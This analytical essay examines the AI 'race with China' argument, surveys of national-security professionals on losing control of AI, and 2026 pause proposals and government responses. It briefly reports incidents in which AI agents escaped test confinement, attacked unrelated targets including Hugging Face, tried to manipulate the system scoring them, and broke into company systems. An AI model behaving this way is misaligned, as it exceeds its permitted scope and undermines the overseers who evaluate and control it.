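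After ChatGPT's release, the race argument became a standard response to regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme of industry testimony. The term refers to the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

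The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Representative Ansari shared Wang's essay when she called for a pause 22 months later.

Transformer's account has its own slant. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on catastrophic risks, and under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded RAND and another think tank that helped to shape the Biden administration's approach to China. Transformer discloses this and does not exempt these groups from criticism. It describes how officials who expected AGI soon, and thought that whoever built it first would dominate, tried to keep advanced chips from China. So both people worried about AI risk and companies that wanted fewer rules helped to spread the race argument.

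By 2026 politicians of both parties were using the race argument to support a wide range of policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* collects examples from a few weeks of hearings. Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, declared an "AI arms race with China" while considering a bill to waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, thought America was close to losing because China was building coal-fired power stations. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited the race to attack the administration for letting companies sell chips to China. Among the companies, Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, whereas Nvidia, which makes them, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

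Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained at a hearing in January that the phrase had become commonplace. "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and asked what strategies lay behind it. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, it is less surprising that Vance answered a question about losing control of AI by talking about China. An experiment that gives officials the race argument again would probably show little effect, because they have heard it for years and any effect on their support for a pause is already present before they read AI 2027.

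The race argument may work less well on voters. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the race could rally Republicans and make data centres more palatable. But he noted that when politicians asked voters to accept higher energy prices for national security during the war with Iran, most weren't persuaded.

### The rivalry behind the message

The race argument could be true even if AI companies profit from it. Transformer's author accepts that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it, and many people who aren't protecting an AI company think the rivalry matters a great deal. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for communications policy, told Roll Call that leading in AI is essential to the country's strategic interests, partly because China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent. He would rather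 other countries adopted American systems. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, also says "the competition itself is real", but he objects to politicians using it to push through policies, such as overriding state laws, that they ought to defend on their merits.

Chinese officials and scientists also talk about competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how rivalry weakens AI rules, quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao, who wrote in a Chinese state newspaper that AI is the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". The paper also notes that China endorses responsible development in general terms but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. Americans who suspect that China would resist an enforceable limit on AI may therefore have drawn that view from statements like these rather than from an advertisement.

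RAND's survey is some evidence that the public's fear of China comes from more than the industry's campaign. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from how people see China in general. If so, showing voters or officials that technology companies have exaggerated the race would probably do little to change their minds about a pause.

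American politicians' constant talk of winning a race could make China less likely to join a pause, even if it doesn't change Americans' opinions of one. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the language of a race is deepening mistrust between the two countries just when they most need to cooperate. The participant and Xiao both have an interest in America toning down this language, but the mechanism is plausible.

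## What do national-security professionals think about AI risk and speed?

National-security professionals would advise a president on any pause, and a 2026 survey suggests that many of them are seriously worried about AI. Half of the respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at about a third or higher. But the group split almost evenly between leaning towards safety and towards speed, and the published results don't show how many would support a pause.

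### Who took the survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 people answered more than 70 questions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026 and offered $150 to everyone who finished. Eighty-seven percent of respondents work or have worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff.

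The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

### Losing control and causing a catastrophe

The median respondent expected AGI in 2032 and superintelligence in 2038, although 20 people said AGI would never lead to superintelligence. The median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

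IST has sometimes described this result inaccurately. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), gives 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected to lose control of AI, but 33 percent is the probability that the median respondent gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which a median estimate of one in three does not support.

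Respondents thought a catastrophe much less likely. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within 50 years below 1 percent. Many evidently expect failures of control that fall well short of mass death, such as an AI agent that breaks into computer networks and that nobody can stop for a while. Most of these professionals therefore consider AI 2027's race ending very unlikely.

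### How much risk is acceptable

IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents said less than 1 percent, which was the most common answer. Twelve percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

The headline result is that 61 percent thought the risk was at or above the level they found acceptable, but this covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers about both their limit and their estimate of the risk. The percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk in a lower range. The 34 people in the first two groups are 31 percent of all 111 respondents. The share would be 80 percent if everyone who did not give both answers also thought the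 risk was at or above their limit.

The answers of the nine people in the middle are also ambiguous, because someone who chose the same range for both the risk and her personal threshold might think the risk is slightly below that threshold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues overstate the result when they write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their personal threshold. The figure is 45 percent, and it comes from half the sample.

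### Speed, safety and agreements

When asked to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent of respondents chose "balanced". Another 32 percent preferred safety, only 12 percent strongly, and 29 percent preferred speed, only 2 percent strongly.

These figures are surprising given the answers on acceptable risk. At least 25 people thought the risk of catastrophe was higher than society should accept for the sake of leading in AI, but only about 13 in the whole survey strongly prioritised safety. So at least about a dozen people thought the risk was unacceptable but at most leaned towards safety.

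Respondents were also ambivalent about international limits. Most (61 percent) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent were opposed. But when they rated six ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, testing and evaluating models came first, with 74 or 79 percent considering it effective (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give both figures), and international coordination came last, with 44 percent. That low rating is discouraging for anyone proposing a verified joint pause.

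Most of the limits respondents supported concern how governments use AI. For example, 96 percent said only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Neither limit restricts how fast companies can build superintelligence.

In a question closer to AI development itself, IST asked what kind of system developers should prioritise, and only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind AI 2027 describes. Declining to prioritise such systems is a much weaker position than wanting to forbid them, however.

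Some respondents emphasised winning the competition in their written answers, while others wanted to move resources into "arms control" measures, even if that somewhat reduced America's AI capabilities. One complained that leaders had focused so much on risk that they limited innovation. Another thought AI was becoming more dangerous sooner than expected. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not count how many respondents held each view. On a separate question about AI's opportunities, they report that most respondents hoped to prevent a conflict rather than win one, but a "vocal minority" saw American primacy as the real advantage.

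### Why worried officials might not want a halt

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report no results about any kind of pause. They do not print the full questionnaire, so IST could have asked about one and left out the answers, but it would probably have published such a striking figure. The survey's other answers suggest several reasons why an official could find the risk unacceptable and still oppose a pause.

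An official who sets a limit on acceptable risk still needs a way to choose when every option exceeds it. If Ruth Adler, the invented Senate adviser, would accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe but expects 10 percent if America races and 8 percent if it pauses alone, both options exceed her limit. Her choice then depends on whether reducing the risk by two percentage points is worth losing America's lead. IST doesn't report how much respondents thought a pause would reduce the risk.

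When the professionals ranked the threats that AI poses to American security, 72 percent put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39 percent included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. A unilateral pause would do little to stop a hostile government from using its own AI to attack computer networks, and might leave America with worse defences.

In national-security work, "too slow" usually refers to the government. Fifty-nine percent of respondents said America's defences against AI threats respond too slowly, which was the most common complaint. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Those still at the Pentagon also work under an official AI strategy, published in January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official can want the military to adopt AI faster and companies to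 develop it more slowly, but may find it awkward to argue for both at once.

Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. They also doubted that the government could act on a warning, and several wrote that no process exists for turning one into a decision. Vance had not known whether the government could pause if AI got out of control, and these responses suggest that it would currently have to improvise.

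### What the sample and the sponsor may have done

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who think AI is unimportant were less likely to be in IST's networks and less likely to spend up to 50 minutes on its survey. Of those who took part, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. The average official at the Pentagon or the State Department probably worries less than these participants about losing control of AI, but the survey cannot show how much less.

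These respondents also differ from the newcomers who were easiest to persuade at the Harvard event. Many have probably heard the main arguments about AI risk long ago, so reading AI 2027 might change their estimates very little. IST does not report which forecasts they had read, so readers cannot tell from their answers whether AI 2027 had already influenced any of them.

The Future of Life Institute could have affected the survey by encouraging questions about catastrophe, or by making people who dislike its campaigns less willing to answer. But the results do not look skewed towards the institute's views. Nearly as many respondents favoured speed as safety, and most thought extinction very unlikely. At the launch, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, named three priorities for policymakers and did not ask for a pause. Mauro reports the priorities as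 protecting poorly funded organisations from cyberattacks, talking to China in detail about AI's dangers, and finding out what the president could do without Congress.

The survey's dates probably matter more than its sponsor. It closed on 15 July, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

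### Foreign-policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a survey over much of the same period. Brandt and Segal describe 362 responses, mostly from CFR members, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Only 12 percent of respondents who gave their sector worked for a national government, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

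CFR asked experts for predictions about 2035 rather than policy preferences. More than 80 percent expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent. When asked what would lead to a binding multilateral agreement, they most often chose a deal between the United States and China, the two countries in the race argument. Brandt and Segal call such a deal "a dim prospect" in their summary of the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

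A person can make these predictions and still support a pause. But pessimism can affect policy, because an official who considers a verified joint pause impossible will see only two options, racing or pausing alone.

The experts divided sharply over how many countries or companies will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46 percent expected only two or three, 54 percent expected dozens, and few answers fell in between. A pause agreed by the United States and China could cover most developers if only a few can build these systems, but if dozens can, others could continue even if both governments complied fully.

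More than 70 percent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make the world's AI rules more coherent, and 9 percent thought it would have minimal effect. These predictions of how governments would react may be wrong, but if governments mostly wait for an accident, a forecast of one may not be enough to persuade them to act.

### Senior leaders in conversation with OpenAI

Interviews can show how officials reason in a way that percentages cannot. For *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff interviewed 18 people, most of them current or former senior national-security figures. They included H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre and later co-wrote the foreword to IST's report.

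Uncertainty dominated the conversations. Shanahan said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees claimed to know the best course of action, but Pat Fitch of Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had a clear priority: "The most important thing is to get there first." Her argument for racing was economic rather than military. She was talking about being first to turn AI into practical advances such as fusion energy, which she thought could let a country "own the economy of the world".

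One interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have heard that AI may transform security but do not feel it. A vivid scenario like AI 2027 might help, which is perhaps the best argument for giving it to officials. Pruet and colleagues instead recommend letting officials experiment and train with the technology itself. That might convince them that AI is powerful without making them more afraid of it.

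Pruet and colleagues also mention AI 2027. They group it with Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and describe both as examining how a small early lead could give a country a decisive advantage. They don't mention the AI that deceives its makers and kills almost everyone. Gyges had complained that readers would remember the race and miss the warning. This summary fits that complaint, and it comes from people who work at the company that OpenBrain most resembles. But it is one sentence in a literature review, and a paper about the balance of power would naturally focus on the race.

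They add that the simple race argument leaves out the danger of a preemptive attack. If AI would give the leading country a sudden, decisive advantage, the country behind has a reason to attack before that happens. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the country behind has much less reason to attack. The leader may therefore be safer with an agreement that preserves rough parity, particularly if it believes that winning would be decisive.

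Pruet and colleagues chose whom to interview, do not count how many held each view, and report no discussion of a pause. Their conclusion that governments need more help from AI companies also benefits OpenAI.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey shows how much officials' opinions can change. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

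Respondents also became more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 37 percent expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent expected it to be negative. A year later, 22 percent expected a positive effect and 55 percent a negative one. A product that officials could try themselves, and a year of news about it, may have changed their views more than any text in the experiments did. Other events that year could also have contributed, and the survey had no comparison group.

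Republican and Democratic local officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. A scenario could therefore persuade officials of both parties that AI is dangerous and still raise support for a pause more in one party than in the other. But local officials' views are a poor guide to a decision about China, since about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict.

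### Legislators in Washington and London

Members of Congress who worry about AI have different concerns. *What Washington Says About AGI* scored legislators' statements and counted roughly 20 who take the prospect of AGI seriously. Two of them, Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal, also worry about safety, whereas Representative Rick Crawford does not discuss the risk of extinction. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April at which members described their fears. John McGuire, a Republican, was concerned that an AI might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. *AI 2027* also warns of AI that disobeys, but McGuire's fear is a reason to want more obedient military AI, which need not involve a pause.

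Surveys of congressional staff have mostly covered ordinary legislation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11 percent of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended. People who doubt that Congress will pass a framework probably don't expect it to approve a pause.

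YouGov surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament in May 2023. Of these, 44 percent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent thought they understood what it would mean for citizens and society (Appraise, *MP survey 2023*, 2023). Only 6 percent believed that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*). The survey is too old to show what MPs think now, and its published findings are about understanding and regulation.

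Since then the campaign group ControlAI has briefed British parliamentarians individually about the risk of extinction. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation of this work, reports that 125 had signed the group's statement by May 2026. The signatures show that many legislators will publicly call superintelligence a security threat after a personal briefing, although some may have already thought so. But ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which a member who opposes any pause could sincerely support.

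## How have governments received actual pause proposals?

By December 2026, no national government appears to have paused the development of more capable AI. Scientists, campaigners and the head of Anthropic had asked for everything from slower progress to an outright ban, and governments had mostly responded with summits, voluntary commitments and talks. A small group of American legislators does want a pause, but the reasons they give in the statements quoted below do not include AI 2027.

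### Two open letters

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company stopped, and Musk had announced his own AI company by July.

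When reporters asked President Biden two weeks later whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen, and that companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. A dozen members of the European Parliament replied with their own letter. They found parts of the original alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and asked for a summit. Britain hosted one that November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, with no mention of a pause.

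The letter may have helped bring about the summit, but ChatGPT was already four months old when the letter came out, and politicians would have been talking about AI anyway. An event's timing can wrongly suggest that the letter caused it. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT nine days after the letter, but it did so because of how OpenAI handled personal data, and it let the service return within a month.

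The institute's October 2025 statement, which the American Enterprise Institute attacked as a gift to China, was narrower. It called for a ban on superintelligence alone, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. No government adopted the proposal. Its signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Their support shows that people with long careers in national security can back a ban, but neither was still in office.

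### Plan A

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own proposal in a new scenario built around a pause that China joins. *AI 2027* had no example of such a pause. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the proposal Plan A because it is what they think should happen. The scenario's title, *AI 2040*, refers to the year superintelligence arrives in the story. It would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not made a deal in 2029.

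Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments do not trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. They begin with new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. Both governments order the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.

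Next the two countries look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors should be able to find many of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 percent of the chips. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors install equipment that monitors what the other is computing. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

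If China had two million advanced chips (an invented figure), it could still hide 1.5 percent of them, or 30,000, which is roughly the number OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. The project calculates that a secret programme of this size would need more than a decade to reach a runaway improvement in AI. The estimate of 98.5 percent seems optimistic because Washington already struggles to trace smuggled chips, although China would help with the search under the deal, which it does not do now.

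The hidden chips are also one reason the plan ends in 2040 instead of lasting indefinitely. Better training methods would let a secret programme do more with the same hardware every year. Another reason is that treaties tend to collapse. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. So under the plan, the countries keep building more capable systems, slowly and in public. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders because nobody may keep AI research secret. The countries also enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence.

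Axios called this a slowdown, while Semafor called it a pause of a couple of years. Both descriptions fit, because development stops briefly within a much longer slowdown.

### Why they wrote another scenario

The AI Futures Project wanted to put its own proposal, Plan A, through the scenario test it had set for other people's proposals. It compares this to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects a war to follow the script. Plan A forecasts what would happen if governments adopted the plan, but does not predict that they will.

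Persuading officials was again a low priority. When Semafor's columnist suggested that an optimistic message might be a better sales pitch than fear, Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors were aiming for careful analysis and would probably annoy a lot of people with clumsy framing. He hoped that "more savvy people" would turn it into something inspiring. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

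Alexander suggests that voters compare Plan A with whatever a politician proposes, such as banning data centres or cutting safety rules to compete with China, and ask whether the politician has thought as far ahead.

In Plan A, China signs partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning America, which is ahead, has less to gain. Alexander acknowledges that the story makes America wise by "narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. Plan A's more doubtful assumption is therefore that America would agree to a joint pause, although the race argument treats China as the obstacle.

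In the story, several "Mythos moments", shocks like the arrival of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model in spring 2026, convince American leaders that they are losing control of events. Reading a scenario does not change their minds. So the AI 2027 team expects officials to respond more to what AI does than to what people write about it.

One reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that even this expected too much of politicians. In his view, the leadership would have to accept by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy and China policy are the same problem, while most politicians see them as separate. He also wondered why a frightened government would negotiate with China before doing something simpler and more popular, such as taking over the AI companies.

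No senior official seems to have responded publicly to Plan A. Officials may have had too little time to do so before the first of the summer's incidents, which began two days after Plan A appeared.

### The incidents and Amodei's essay

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents were supposed to be confined to a test, but NDTV Profit reports that they went beyond their tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them. Later that month Anthropic admitted that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, and in early September it disclosed a further case. These incidents did little lasting damage, but they gave officials real examples of AI agents doing what nobody had asked them to do, which no scenario could provide.

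Employees of AI companies also published an open letter that July, "Pacing the Frontier". None of the officials quoted below refers to it, but Amodei gave his September essay a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei wanted slower progress mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to improve itself, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on safety standards, and international cooperation, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose* reports that he thought gaining even a year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

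The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another rival who supported Amodei, and reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry body to set safety standards. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, a Greek report that draws on the Washington Post, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body before the essay came out. Amodei also wanted a limited exemption from antitrust law, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking it.

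This request was much smaller than the one in the 2023 letter, and it came from people who would lose money if the government agreed. It had about as good a chance as any proposal of this kind would have.

### Trump's refusal

Trump answered on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland. He said that "very negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not materialize, and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. The next day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. Trump told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. He wrote on social media that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

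Besides the race argument, Trump was arguing that the danger isn't real, which would make a pause pointless even if China joined it. Vance had been more open to the possibility of danger in 2025, when he at least treated Douthat's question about AI getting out of control as a good one.

The combination makes sense given what Trump believes. A country that expects to win can do better by racing than by joining a pause if the risk of catastrophe is small enough, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and Trump thinks America is winning and the risk is close to zero. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said about cooperating with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). An assurance that inspectors could catch Chinese cheating would not have answered his objection, because he would first have had to believe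 in the danger.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, replied instead that he supported the companies' decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. He also thought they were trying to protect themselves from lawsuits. In an interview reported in Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), Vance similarly told anyone building Frankenstein to stop.

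Sacks is right that a company can delay its own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so that autumn. But a company that stops alone risks losing ground to competitors, just as a country does. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote at the end of November that shared standards were needed so that cautious companies would not fall behind careless ones (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*).

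Officials had some reason to doubt the companies' sincerity, though. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. The companies' pleas for regulation are less persuasive if they want weak rules, as Bullock fears, or strict ones that shut out competitors, as Sacks and Vance suspect.

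### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump promised never to stifle AI and signed an accord with the heads of six leading AI companies. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. According to the Russian news report *Вэнс: ИИ может превратить людей в наемных рабов* (Nakanune.ru, 2026), the signatories wanted to balance oversight with support for the industry without slowing America down.

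The accord resembles the first of Amodei's three steps in that outsiders would check the companies' work. It does not include slower progress, the part that made his essay controversial. The White House had made a similar choice with the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

### Legislators who want a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.) made the most far-reaching proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release an advanced model. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison and that current employees of OpenAI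 and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning them during the pause. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about twice that much computing in 2022, so the pause would cover every leading model now on sale. Taken literally, the ban on modifying models would stop a company from retraining one to remove a dangerous flaw, unless the bill makes an exception.

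The pause would end when the department is ready, and nothing in the published descriptions makes it depend on China. The race argument is strongest against a unilateral pause like this one, and the bill's critics say that the pause could make America less competitive. How much of its lead America would lose depends on how long the government takes to set up the department. A six-month pause would leave most of the lead intact, but a president could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department's posts empty. A president who opposed the pause would have reason to fill them quickly, which might make it shorter than Sanders intends.

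Other members of Congress have asked for less. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk. House Speaker Mike Johnson criticised the idea of Congress acting on AI at all.

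In these accounts, only the bills without a pause have a Republican sponsor. Sanders has found some allies on the right outside Congress, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who appeared at the same AI conference as he did in September. But his bill never left committee. It will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They will do so in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Yassamin Ansari, who reposted Alexandr Wang's essay that month, wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". She had already committed to a pause in September, two months before Wang wrote the essay, as one of the House bill's original sponsors. Even if most Democrats agreed with her, Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

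### Talks with China

The Chinese government has not proposed a pause either, but it has been more willing than Trump to discuss international rules. In June 2026, according to Semafor, its top diplomat said that Beijing was speeding up plans for a global organisation for AI cooperation. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected international regulation. The next day, the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down.

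CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that same week and agreed to set up a safety channel. Each country would use it to alert the other to serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the purpose is to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

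When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese state media reported that Xi told Trump, more broadly, that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

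Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He said the problem with superintelligence, his name for all AI, is that "it may be too super". KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls the announcement a significant change but notes that Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

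Two months earlier he had called the danger a hoax, so he may have come to take it slightly more seriously. But he had not moved towards supporting a pause, and at the same briefing he urged American communities to accept more data centres. Still, a verified joint pause would require the two governments to tell each other about dangerous systems and compare how they test them. The talks could lead in that direction, or they could produce only an emergency phone line that goes unanswered.

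### What officials say moved them

Sanders has explained his position at the greatest length. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he called AI a national emergency and demanded a pause. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* lists his evidence. He cited polls and local votes against data centres. He also repeated the British prime minister's statement that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, and the Australian prime minister's statement that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's health system. He said his greatest concern was the future of the human race, and cited Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, in support.

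But Sanders had wanted slower development before any of this year's incidents, so they cannot be the origin of his position. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* describes a December 2025 television interview in which Sanders talked mainly about people losing their jobs. The incidents gave him new arguments and probably a larger audience.

His account of the voters is also questionable. Sanders said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to stop or limit new data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed, and that voters were worried mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A vote against a local data centre doesn't necessarily reflect an opinion about superintelligence.

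Casar's stated reason is that a few billionaires are developing a technology that they themselves admit endangers countless lives. Bessent cites the risk of a misunderstanding with China. Trump has said only that AI may be too powerful. KDLG mentions that Trump was facing a series of technology outages and had just replaced the White House's cyber director, and that voters in both parties had opposed unlimited data centres, but he did not give any of these as his reason.

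The officials cite incidents, voters and warnings from people who build AI, but none cites AI 2027 or Plan A. This is weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect, because a politician defending a decision will more readily cite a hacked health system than a scenario they read online. Sanders might have given the same speech even if AI 2027 had been what decided his position.

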